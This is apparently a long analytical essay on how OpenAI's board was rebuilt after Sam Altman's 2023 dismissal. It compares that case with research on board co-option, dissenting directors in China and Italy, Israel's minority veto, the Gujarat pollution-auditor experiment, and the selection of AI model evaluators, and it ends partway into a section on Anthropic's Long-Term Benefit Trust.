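OpenAI was a nonprofit whose directors elected one another, and it controlled a business whose investors had no vote in those elections. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had no block of votes to protect him when four of the six directors dismissed him on November 17, 2023. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

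A lawsuit has since made public much of what happened in between. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued Altman, OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, for allegedly betraying the nonprofit's mission, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. The exhibits include text messages in which Altman discussed possible directors with Microsoft's executives. GeekWire points out that the exhibits are a partial record, because Musk's side selected them to support his claims.

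### A deadlocked board

Three directors had left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023, and nobody had replaced them. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, that left three employees and three outsiders. The employees were Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reports that the directors spoke to candidates for the empty seats but could not agree on any.

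The employees and the outsiders had three votes each, so neither group could fill a seat without a vote from the other. In October Altman tried to have Toner removed over a research paper she had co-written that included some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Her departure would have left three employees and two outsiders, and the employees could then have chosen every new director by voting together.

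The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) reports on this dispute. People familiar with the board's thinking said that Altman misrepresented directors' views to one another and suggested that the others already wanted Toner to resign. An OpenAI spokesperson said this differed significantly from Altman's recollection. Sutskever had taken part in discussions about removing Toner, but he sided with the three outsiders and gave them the fourth vote they needed to dismiss Altman.

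The directors had wider complaints too. McCauley testified at the trial that they doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra.

### What each side could threaten

The directors who had dismissed Altman had the formal power to choose their own successors, but Altman had the support of most employees and of Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and publicly offered to hire him and his colleagues. Over the weekend, Microsoft had prepared the legal papers for a new subsidiary to employ them. It estimated that hiring the whole team would cost roughly $25 billion.

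If the staff had left, the directors would have kept full control of a nonprofit with very little to oversee. The chief executive had power because he was hard to replace, as in the bargaining model of boards. At OpenAI, that power came from his staff's loyalty and Microsoft's offer, and all the board seats were open to negotiation at the same time.

### Altman consults Microsoft

On November 21, Altman texted with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Nadella later added Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to the conversation. Meanwhile, OpenAI's interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, was talking to the remaining directors.

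At first the plan was for a board of five. Altman wrote that Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, was definite and that other seats were still open. He asked whether Nadella would accept another candidate, and Nadella answered "No". Scott also gave one candidate a "strong no", then repeated it more forcefully.

The names became public only during Nadella's testimony in May 2026. Scott objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire. He suggested Bing Gordon, a video game executive, but dropped the suggestion when Nadella brought up Gordon's connections to Amazon, where Gordon had been a director for 14 years. Nadella testified that he opposed both candidates because of their ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI.

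The Microsoft executives were enthusiastic about other candidates. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Smith recommended two people with links to Netflix. Scott supplied a longer list and jokingly offered to quit for six months and take a seat himself. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem and that he wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

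An investor can reasonably want to keep a competitor's allies away from a company it depends on, but that is a different aim from finding directors who will supervise the chief executive well. Greene might have been an excellent check on Altman and still been unacceptable to Microsoft.

None of the people Microsoft suggested joined the first new board. Altman eventually proposed Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce who had chaired Twitter's board. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation into Altman's dismissal.

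Smith thought Summers was too "mercurial" and warned Altman that his future would depend on Summers. Altman answered that he would accept that, given his conversations with Summers and the state of the talks. He called the arrangement "bullshit", said he wanted to save the company, and asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept it. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

These messages show Altman discussing his future overseers with his largest investor and speaking to at least one of them before the appointment. They also show him settling for a board he disliked.

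Nadella's defence, as GeekWire reported from the courtroom, was that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Formally, the board could have, because Microsoft had no seat on it. Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it an effective veto over certain major decisions, such as mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure, but no power to elect directors. However, Microsoft gave its objections to Altman while he was still working out whom to propose. If he dropped a candidate because Nadella said no, the directors may never have considered that person, and their freedom to ignore Microsoft would have made no difference.

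### What the outgoing directors obtained

The outgoing directors were bargaining over the same seats. They did not want to give in to demands that they all resign, and they did not want Altman and Brockman back on the board. They also refused to add people who might not stand up to the two men, according to a person familiar with the talks, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (2023).

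Deccan Herald's *Five days of chaos* reports that three directors spent most of that Tuesday on video calls about possible boards and talked to Nadella several times. They wanted members who would limit Altman's power and support an independent investigation of his conduct. Altman's allies proposed a board of D'Angelo, Summers and Taylor, which fits the text messages. The directors accepted Summers because they considered him an independent thinker with enough management experience to hold his ground, which may be much the same thing that made Smith nervous about him.

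Both sides had some reason to want each of the three.

| Director | Why Altman's side could accept him | Why the outgoing directors could accept him |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Altman proposed him | The old board had already talked to him about a seat |
| Summers | Altman had spoken with him and was willing to take the risk | They thought he could resist Altman |
| D'Angelo | Altman included him in the proposal | He had voted to dismiss Altman, and they pressed for him to stay |

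Altman's team first demanded that he return and that every director resign. The directors held out, which kept D'Angelo on the board and won them an independent investigation and a say in who the new members would be. They wanted D'Angelo to stay partly so that someone on the board would remember what had led to the crisis.

So neither side chose the new board alone. Altman had far more influence than a dismissed chief executive normally would, since he could help decide which candidates were put forward and threaten the directors with the loss of their staff. The evidence about the directors' aims comes largely from anonymous people close to them, who had an interest in making a retreat look like a compromise. Altman's texts are better evidence because he wrote them at the time, but they cover his conversation with Microsoft, not what the directors said to one another.

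### The new board judges Altman

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the old board's decision to dismiss Altman. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, not worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

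Toner and McCauley continued to object. In an article for *The Economist*, they accused Altman of undermining the board's oversight and encouraging a "toxic culture of lying". The Decoder reported that Taylor and Summers publicly rejected the accusations and pointed to the WilmerHale review.

This looks like deference, but who appointed the directors is only one possible reason for their reluctance to dismiss Altman. The two men may simply have believed the results of the large investigation they had seen. They also faced the threat that had defeated their predecessors. Almost the whole staff had threatened to leave a few months earlier, and even a board made up entirely of strangers to Altman might have hesitated to dismiss him again.

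### Appointments and departures since

Under the November deal, the three directors were to appoint up to six more. In March, OpenAI (2024) announced the first of these: Desmond-Hellmann, the former Sony executive and lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI described their careers at length but did not say who searched for candidates or who proposed these three. In a separate statement on the WilmerHale review, it called their arrival an "election". Altman rejoined the board at the same time, so the voters were Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

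Court exhibits show that Nadella suggested Desmond-Hellmann to Altman in November, four months before she joined the board. Without the lawsuit, outsiders would not have known that OpenAI's largest investor had recommended her to its chief executive. The recommendation doesn't prove that she owed her seat to Microsoft. She had led one of the world's largest charities and served on several company boards, so any search for a nonprofit director might have turned up her name.

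The board then added someone with the technical safety background that the earlier recruits lacked. In August 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that Zico Kolter had joined the board and its Safety and Security Committee. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI models robust. Some employees had worried about the earlier recruits' lack of safety background. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the directors who arrived after the crisis lacked the same kind of safety experience as those they replaced.

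By May 2026 Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Adebayo Ogunlesi, the chairman of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners, had also joined, and Simo had left. Summers resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. There is no sign that he left over a disagreement with Altman, so his resignation does not count as dissent, but it removed the director whom the old board had expected to hold his ground.

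In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, announced two more directors: David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the financial company BNY. Taylor praised their experience of running global institutions. The announcement again leaves out who searched for them, who suggested them and how the board decided. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connects the choice to a possible stock market listing in 2027. On that view, the board wanted directors who would reassure public investors, which could be true whether Altman proposed them or had no part in the choice.

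If OpenAI listed its shares, later board appointments might be a little easier to trace, because the disclosure rules on who recommended new independent directors would apply. OpenAI might still not need an independent nominating committee, since the Foundation's rights over its board could exempt it as a controlled company.

The most recent arrival, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. He researches AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a full director only at the Foundation and attends the company's board as a nonvoting observer. He also sits on the Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. Taylor, who chairs both boards, welcomed his technical judgement,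 but the Foundation did not disclose who first approached him.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as the owners' returns. The OpenAI Foundation holds a minority of the shares but controls the company because it can appoint and remove the directors. The Foundation's board still fills its own vacancies.

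In principle the nonprofit oversees the company's board, which oversees the executives, but most of the same people sit on both boards. In May 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors made up the company's entire board, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The eighth, Kolter, sat only on the Foundation's board. Vélez and Vince then joined both boards, and Christiano joined the Foundation's. If nobody has left since, the Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom make up the company's board.

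Suppose the company's directors approved a product launch that conflicted with the nonprofit's mission. The Foundation could replace them, but nine of the eleven people deciding whether to do so would be judging their own decision. Only Kolter and Christiano would not have had a vote on the launch. Sharing directors helps the Foundation's board understand the business and makes the two boards less likely to obstruct each other, but it also means that the Foundation's board adds little oversight when the company's board has made a mistake.

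The main exception is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety and security practices throughout OpenAI, including the company. Taylor testified that the nonprofit's board needs such a committee but the company's does not. The committee's chair therefore has no seat on the board responsible for the business.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the restructuring for about a year. OpenAI made several commitments in connection with those reviews, including that the safety committee would stay at the Foundation and could halt the release of a model. The Foundation credits the two officials with strengthening its governance, but the commitments do not let either of them choose a director. At Anthropic, by contrast, a separate trust selects part of the board.

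Altman, the chief executive, sits on both boards. He was on neither between November 2023 and March 2024, so he had no vote when the three directors elected Desmond-Hellmann and her two colleagues. Six of the Foundation's eleven directors (Kolter, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince and Christiano) joined after he returned as a voting member of its board, which fills its own seats. He may have stepped aside from some of those decisions, and one vote seldom settles an election, but he had at least as much formal right to take part as any other director.

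### How much of the board is co-opted?

Co-option, the share of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office, is easy to calculate for an ordinary company. At OpenAI it depends on whether Altman's tenure is counted from 2019, when he first became chief executive, or from November 2023, when he regained the job a few days after losing it on November 17. Two interim chief executives served in between.

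For the board that dismissed Altman, only the 2019 date makes sense. McCauley had joined in November 2018. Toner joined in 2021, so she counts as co-opted. The calculation assumes that Brockman, Sutskever and D'Angelo joined before Altman's appointment. Brockman and Sutskever helped to found OpenAI, but D'Angelo's joining date is less certain. One director in six was therefore co-opted, or 0.17. If D'Angelo joined after Altman became chief executive, the figure is 0.33.

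The next table shows the board from then on. In the last column, Altman's tenure starts with his return. Taylor and Summers do not count as co-opted because they joined when he returned, not afterward.

| Board | Directors | Co-option, tenure from 2019 | Co-option, tenure from his return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal, November 2023 | 6 | 0.17 | not applicable |
| After the deal, November 2023 | 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
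| March 2024 | 7 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Foundation, May 2026 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Foundation, after Christiano joined | 11 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Company, after Vélez and Vince joined | 9 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The choice of date matters most in the second row. If we count Altman's tenure from his return, none of the directors on the three-person board he had proposed count as co-opted. But Altman had helped decide who these directors would be, so the 2019 date makes more sense for this board.

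The two dates now lead to much the same conclusion because most of the directors joined after both. Even the lower figure for the Foundation, 0.73, is well above the average of 0.47 that Coles and colleagues found among listed American companies. Counting Taylor as co-opted in the last column would raise the Foundation's lower figure to 0.82. If D'Angelo joined after Altman first became chief executive, the figure based on 2019 would be 0.91.

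The share of directors who are independent and joined before the chief executive's tenure began has fallen too. On the board that dismissed Altman, D'Angelo and McCauley were two of six (0.33), almost exactly the average in the same research. If Altman's tenure is counted from 2019, D'Angelo is now the only one of eleven (0.09). If it is counted from his return, Taylor also qualifies, provided that he counts as independent, and the share is 0.18. Taylor runs his own AI company, Sierra, and told Robison (2024) that he would step aside whenever its interests might overlap with OpenAI's.

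The old board also shows why these figures should be read with caution, since co-option classified several of its six members badly. Toner, the only co-opted director, voted to dismiss Altman, who had tried to remove her a month earlier. Brockman, who was not co-opted, resigned from the company in protest at the dismissal. The measure treats McCauley as free of Altman's influence because she joined before he became chief executive, but he was already co-chair of the board at the time.

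### Would a captured board appoint a critic?

A board is captured if its directors defer to the executives they are supposed to oversee. High co-option, the large overlap between the two boards and Altman's vote make capture at OpenAI plausible. Christiano's appointment is the best single piece of evidence against capture.

On the day he joined, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He put the risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He said he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that developers could slow down where necessary, and that outsiders should judge them by verifiable behaviour and results.

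In October 2023 Altman complained about Toner's paper because, he said, any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight. Three years later his board added Christiano, who criticised OpenAI publicly on his first day. Christiano's appointment suggests that the directors did not want only people who would protect the company's image. The Foundation also described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

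Toner's paper, however, seemed to praise a rival while criticising OpenAI, whereas Christiano criticised the whole industry and wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. An executive can tolerate criticism of the whole industry more easily, because it gives customers and regulators no reason to prefer a competitor.

It is also unclear whether Christiano disagrees with OpenAI's management about the danger. He cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, and he writes that a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the risks of rapid self-improvement resonated with him. Many of the company's researchers and leaders have voiced similar fears. A board that chose only people who agreed with management could therefore still have chosen him. He and management would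 be more likely to disagree over a particular decision, for example if the safety committee wanted to delay a model that the executives were determined to release.

He has some personal reasons to be less deferential than a typical recruit. He does not depend on OpenAI for his standing, because his reputation rests on years of alignment research and he founded a nonprofit in the field. But he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working under Altman for part of that time. A listed company could disregard that job when judging his independence, because the stock exchange's test covers only the previous three years. He also remains an adviser at the US government centre that evaluates advanced AI models, where he must stay out of all model evaluations and anything else concerning OpenAI.

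His formal power is small, with one vote in eleven at the Foundation and none at the company. He could have the most effect through the safety committee. If the other directors ignored him, he could resign and explain why. Because the Foundation presented his appointment as a way to strengthen its oversight, a resignation in protest would embarrass OpenAI, particularly shortly before a stock market listing. That gives the other directors some reason to listen to him.

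## Do overseers object more when someone else appointed them?

Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board will matter most when he disagrees with the other directors, and outsiders may never learn whether he does. American companies don't have to publish how each director voted, so research on co-option has mostly judged boards by results, such as who lost a job and what the chief executive earned. China, by contrast, makes listed companies disclose their directors' objections, and Italy reserves board seats for smaller shareholders' nominees.

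### When the chair who chose them leaves

Chinese listed companies have had to appoint independent directors since 2001. The most powerful person on the board is usually the chair, who represents the dominant shareholder. *Dissenting Directors* (Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo, 2016), a study of Italian boards that also reviews the Chinese research, reports that the chair almost always picks the independent directors from his own social circle. Those directors must issue opinions on major decisions.

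In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, Ma and Khanna (2013) examined more than 24,000 opinions from independent directors between 2001 and 2010. Open criticism of management was rare, and directors who objected tended to give mild reasons. After allowing for differences between companies and boards, they found that directors were more likely to object once the chair who had appointed them had left.

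Directors also objected more in the 60 days before either they or the chair left the board. These periods made up 4% of an independent director's average tenure but contained 27% of the dissent.

The timing helps to separate the reasons why a director might defer to the person who chose her.

| Reason for deferring | After the chair who chose her has left | Shortly before she leaves herself |
|---|---|---|
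| She already shared his views | More dissent only if his successor changes course | No change |
| Gratitude | More dissent | No change, because she still owes him the seat |
| Hope of another term | No lasting change, because his successor now influences renewals | More dissent |
| Friendship | More dissent, unless his successor is also a friend | Little change |

Dissent rose in both situations, which no single row predicts. Gratitude or friendship would explain the first increase, and no longer hoping for renewal would explain the second. The published version, *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), describes the relationship as an exchange in which directors feel indebted for the seat and support the chair in return. Such an exchange would weaken once either side was about to leave.

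The 60-day result has other possible explanations. A director may resign because she quarrelled with the chair, rather than object because she was about to leave. A scandal could also prompt objections and force out the chair within the same two months. The rise in dissent after the chair has left is harder to explain this way, although a company in trouble may both replace its chair and give its directors more to object to.

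Some chairs leave for reasons unrelated to their company's troubles. Khanna and Ma, in their own summary of the research, note that the Communist Party regularly moves the chairs of state-owned companies to other boards. If directors also objected more after these routine moves, there would be stronger evidence that directors defer to the person who appointed them. Khanna and Ma also suspect that China shows less dissent than other countries would, because companies that must disclose objections try harder to settle them beforehand.

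### Directors voting on the same proposal

Since 2004, China has required companies to disclose opposing votes, including the director's name and reasons. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) used these disclosures to find 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 that at least one independent director had opposed. It counted abstentions as opposition because a proposal needs majority support to pass. Opposition was rare, occurring in about 0.6% of board meetings, and 94% of independent directors never opposed a proposal.

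Boards with many objections may differ from other boards in many ways, so Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal. Because the company, the chair and the proposal were the same for all of them, only differences between the directors could explain why one objected and another did not. The independent directors split on 721 proposals, and about 34% of their votes on those proposals were objections.

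Independent directors in China can serve at most two three-year terms at the same company, so only those in their first term can hope to be reappointed. First-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to object than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal. They had reason to be careful, because companies reappointed 55.6% of the directors who had not objected and 44.6% of those who had.

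Greater experience does not seem to account for the difference, which remained after controlling for each director's time in the industry. Second-term directors are the ones the company chose to keep, so they should be more agreeable than average, yet they objected more. The prospect of renewal can explain this, but gratitude can't easily do so, because both groups owed their seats to the company's insiders.

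Directors also objected less if they shared a former employer, military unit, university or birthplace with the chair, the chief executive or the ultimate owner. Among the professions, lawyers objected most, and chief executives and chairs of other companies least. Younger directors and those with more press coverage were more willing to object, perhaps because they had more to gain from a reputation for toughness or more to lose from a scandal.

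When Jiang and colleagues compared different boards instead of directors on the same board, the effect of the first term disappeared and even reversed slightly. They suggest that managers avoid putting doubtful proposals to directors who are ready to oppose them. Suppose an owner wants his company to buy a worthless warehouse from his brother. If he expects three second-term directors to object, he may never propose it, and the board's record will show no dissent. A count of objections therefore misses the proposals that directors deter, and a board with few objections can be either very weak or very strong.

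### What an objection costs, and what it achieves

About 92% of the disputed proposals passed anyway. Independent directors usually held only about a third of the seats, so they could rarely block anything. But their objections alerted people outside the boardroom. In the week of an objection, press coverage of the company rose to more than four times its normal level. The share price fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average around the announcement. Banks later lent the company less, and the market regulator almost always opened an investigation.

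Directors who objected took a risk. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, 10.7% of objectors left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of other directors. The link between objecting and leaving early was clear only among younger and less well-known directors. Objectors did not leave their other boards any faster than their colleagues there, so they were not simply retiring.

Objectors also benefited. Over the next three years, they gained an average of 0.15 more board seats at other companies than colleagues who had kept quiet, or about one extra seat for every seven objectors. When regulators punished a company for wrongdoing, an independent director who had objected had about a 31% chance of being personally penalized, compared with an average of 44%, though the evidence for this difference is fairly weak.

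Ma and Khanna found the opposite effect on careers. Dissent made a director more likely to drop out of the market for directorships, at an estimated cost of more than 10% of annual income. Marchetti and colleagues describe an American study by Cassandra Marshall in which directors who resigned in open disagreement lost a net 85% of their board seats over the next five years.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different comparisons. Jiang and colleagues compared objectors with silent directors on the same board, whose reputations may also have suffered when the company got into trouble. Marshall's directors had all given up at least one seat by resigning, and some would have retired within five years anyway. It is unclear whether other companies reward objectors. The risk to objectors is clearer at their present company, where the person who appointed them has the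 most influence.

### Seats the controlling shareholder cannot fill

All this evidence concerns directors whom insiders chose, and who then had stronger or weaker reasons to please them. Testing whether a different appointer matters requires directors whom insiders did not choose, and there are some in Italy.

Most Italian listed companies have a dominant shareholder, who would win every seat in an ordinary election. In 2005, after several financial scandals, Italy made slate voting compulsory for their boards. Any shareholder or group with a minimum stake, generally 1% to 2% of the shares, can propose a list of candidates, and shareholders vote for whole lists. The list with the most votes fills the board, except that at least one director must come from the runner-up.

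In an invented example, a company has nine board seats and 100 million shares. The controlling shareholder owns 45 million and a group of investment funds owns 16 million. Small shareholders cast another 19 million votes, and the rest don't vote.

| | Controlling shareholder's list | Funds' list |
|---|---|---|
| Votes from those who proposed the list | 45 million | 16 million |
| Votes from small shareholders | 12 million | 7 million |
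| Total | 57 million (71%) | 23 million (29%) |
| Seats under the Italian rule, with one seat reserved | 8 | 1 |
| Seats under American plurality voting | 9 | 0 |
| Seats in proportion to votes | 6 | 3 |

Under plurality voting, each of the controlling shareholder's nine candidates would get 57 million votes and each of the funds' candidates 23 million, so the funds would win no seats. Slate voting gives them one seat, which is well below their share of the votes. A company can reserve more seats in its bylaws.

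The controlling shareholder could try to win the reserved seat too, by secretly arranging a second list and giving it 24 million of his votes. His main list would still lead with 33 million, and the second list would beat the funds' list by a million. To prevent this, the law disregards a runner-up list connected to the winning one.

The funds usually prepare their list through their trade association. Its rules require candidates to be independent of both the company and the funds that support them, and to promise not to take an executive job at the company while they serve. So these directors have a different appointer, but they are not supposed to act as its agents. Where funds win seats, they win few, an average of 2.3 at large companies and 1.3 at small ones in 2015.

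### Who objects on Italian boards

Marchetti and colleagues searched company filings and the financial press from 2003 to early 2016 for independent directors who had openly opposed their boards. They found 54 cases: 26 resignations, 23 votes against and 5 abstentions. They compared these with 73 cases in which an independent director had resigned or abstained without any sign of conflict, for example because of ill health.

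Shareholders other than the controlling one had appointed 42.5% of the directors in the open disputes (about 23 of 54), but only 5.4% of those in the peaceful cases (about 4 of 73). A few frequent objectors do not explain the gap. Two directors account for ten of the disputes, but even if minority shareholders had appointed both, leaving them out would lower the 42.5% only to about 30%.

A more serious problem is that the disputes happened at larger companies with less concentrated ownership, where funds own more shares and win more seats. The cases without disputes come from smaller companies with stronger owners, where minority-appointed directors are probably rarer. If funds chose two of the five independent directors at a larger company, and all five were equally likely to object, the funds' directors would still account for 40% of the disputes there, close to the actual figure.

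The Italian finding fits the idea that directors object more when someone else has appointed them, but much of the gap could reflect the kinds of company where minority-appointed directors serve, which the study does not adjust for. A better test would compare these directors with other independent directors voting on the same proposal, as the Chinese research did for directors in their first and second terms.

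Differences in publicity could also inflate the gap. Italian companies don't have to disclose how individual directors vote, and board minutes are private. A dispute usually becomes public only if the director wants it known, a journalist takes an interest or a regulator asks. A director nominated by the funds has outside investors who would like to hear about her objection, while one chosen by the controlling shareholder might object just as firmly and tell nobody. The 54 cases therefore leave out some disputes, and directors with outside backers may be overrepresented among them.

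Directors chosen by controlling shareholders do sometimes dissent publicly. The researchers found 70 public disputes involving directors who were not independent, and minority shareholders had appointed fewer than 4% of those directors. Half of the disputes were resignations over the company's governance.

Directors may also object for reasons other than good judgement. Marchetti and colleagues point to vanity and private agendas, and add that constant conflict can destroy trust on a board. Under Italian law, a director who has her dissent recorded in the minutes and reports it to the company's statutory auditors can escape liability for a decision that turns out badly, provided she was not negligent. A nervous director might therefore vote against a risky but sensible investment to protect herself.

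Share prices fell by about 0.7% when a director voted against the board, and by 1% when minority shareholders had appointed that director. Investors may have learned from the vote that the deal was bad, or they may have disliked seeing a divided board. There were only 19 such cases, and other company news often came out at the same time, so the figures can't separate these explanations or show whether the objectors were right.

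### Israel's minority veto

A director in a reserved seat can object and warn outsiders, but the other eight can outvote her. A 2011 reform in Israel gave smaller shareholders a veto over the pay of controlling shareholders and their relatives who worked as executives at the company. Fried, Kamar and Yafeh (2020) studied the reform in *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling*.

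The reform required such pay to win a majority of the votes cast by the other shareholders, up from a third. If 4 million of those votes were for the owner's salary and 6 million against, the salary would have passed under the old rule but would fail under the new one.

The reform held down these executives' pay. Some quit or kept working for little or nothing, in circumstances suggesting that shareholders would have refused their usual pay. This is stronger evidence of an effect than the Italian figures, because the law changed for reasons outside any one company's control and the researchers could see what happened to pay.

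But Israel gave the decision to people who were independent of the controlling shareholder and had their own money at stake, without changing who appointed the directors. The result supports the idea that such people will refuse an insider when they have the power to. A director appointed by minority shareholders is similarly independent of the insider but has much less power, so she may object just as readily but change much less.

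### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

The best experiment on choosing overseers took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to check their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year trial of a different arrangement. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, the trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 plants under the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. 3ie's *Strengthening environmental audits improves reporting and reduces pollution* (2019) sets out the differences.

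| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant paid directly | A fixed fee from a central pool |
| Checks on the auditor | No added checks | Independent agencies re-checked a random selection of reports |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. If the limit were 100 units, for example, a plant that emitted 130 might get a report of 98. Duflo and colleagues found that under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that should have failed. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on falsely low reports.

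The researchers chose at random which plants got the new system, so it almost certainly caused the improvement. This is much stronger evidence than any of the boardroom studies provide. But the experiment tested the system as a whole, and assigning the overseers was only one part of it.

An invented example shows why the parts are hard to separate. A proper inspection costs the auditor $200 in time and equipment. An auditor chosen by the plant also loses a client worth $1,000 if he reports a violation. Independent agencies re-check one report in five, and an auditor they catch lying loses $2,000 of future work, so a lie costs him $400 on average.

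| | Without re-checks | With re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| The plant chooses the auditor | A lie saves $1,200 and costs nothing, so he lies | A lie saves $1,200 and costs $400, so he lies |
| Random assignment | A lie saves $200 and costs nothing, so he invents a figure | A lie saves $200 and costs $400, so he inspects and tells the truth |

With the numbers in this example, neither reform works alone. An auditor with no client to please still has no reason to do the work, and a modest risk of being caught does not outweigh the loss of a client. But if the agencies re-checked four reports in five, a lie would cost the auditor $1,600 on average, and even an auditor chosen by the plant would tell the truth.

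The Gujarat experiment compared only the top-left and bottom-right cells of this table. To find out how much assignment contributed, researchers would also need some plants with random assignment but no re-checks, and others with re-checks but no random assignment. The effect of the bonus is slightly easier to separate because there was no bonus in the first year, so it could have affected that year's reports only if auditors expected it.

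The lesson also applies only partly to boards. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and show that the first one lied, but nobody can re-check a director's decision to keep a chief executive in the same way, so a board would have to rely more on how its directors are appointed. Directors are also much less interchangeable than auditors, so it is hard to imagine assigning them at random.

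### Who picks the evaluators of AI models

Outside evaluators of advanced AI models have more in common with Gujarat's auditors. They test whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards work, and another team can often repeat the tests. The developer usually chooses the evaluators.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. It doesn't require them to hire any, and those that do can choose their own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to let independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, though the developers still find and appoint these evaluators themselves. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for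 cases where the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

The main exception in European law is the European Commission's power under the AI Act to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power, for example, when the developer's own information is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the law. The developer then has no say in who examines the model. The power allows the Commission to step in, but it does not provide for a routine check on every release.

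Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models, and they don't depend on developers for income. But the institute has relied on developers agreeing to give it access before release. A developer that disliked the institute's findings could offer less access next time, though it could not replace the institute's staff the way a Gujarat plant could replace its auditor.

A closer copy of the Gujarat system would have a public body keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each model at random, pay the evaluators from a levy on developers and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. This would be difficult because few organisations have the necessary skills. If only three could test a model for a particular danger and two already worked for the developer, only one would be left, and a random draw would be pointless.

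## Who chooses Anthropic's directors, and who chooses the trustees?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic, chooses most of the company's directors. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic and do not work there, so the directors they choose should owe little to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, and the trustees still consult the company when they choose new ones.

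### A share that elects directors

Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation. But as Anthropic explains, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue its directors. The company therefore created an unusual kind of shareholder that has votes but no money at stake.

In 2021 Anthropic wrote an early version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the documents for an investment round. The committee was not due to elect anyone until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic and its lawyers redesigned it as a trust. A special class of shares, Class T, lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design.

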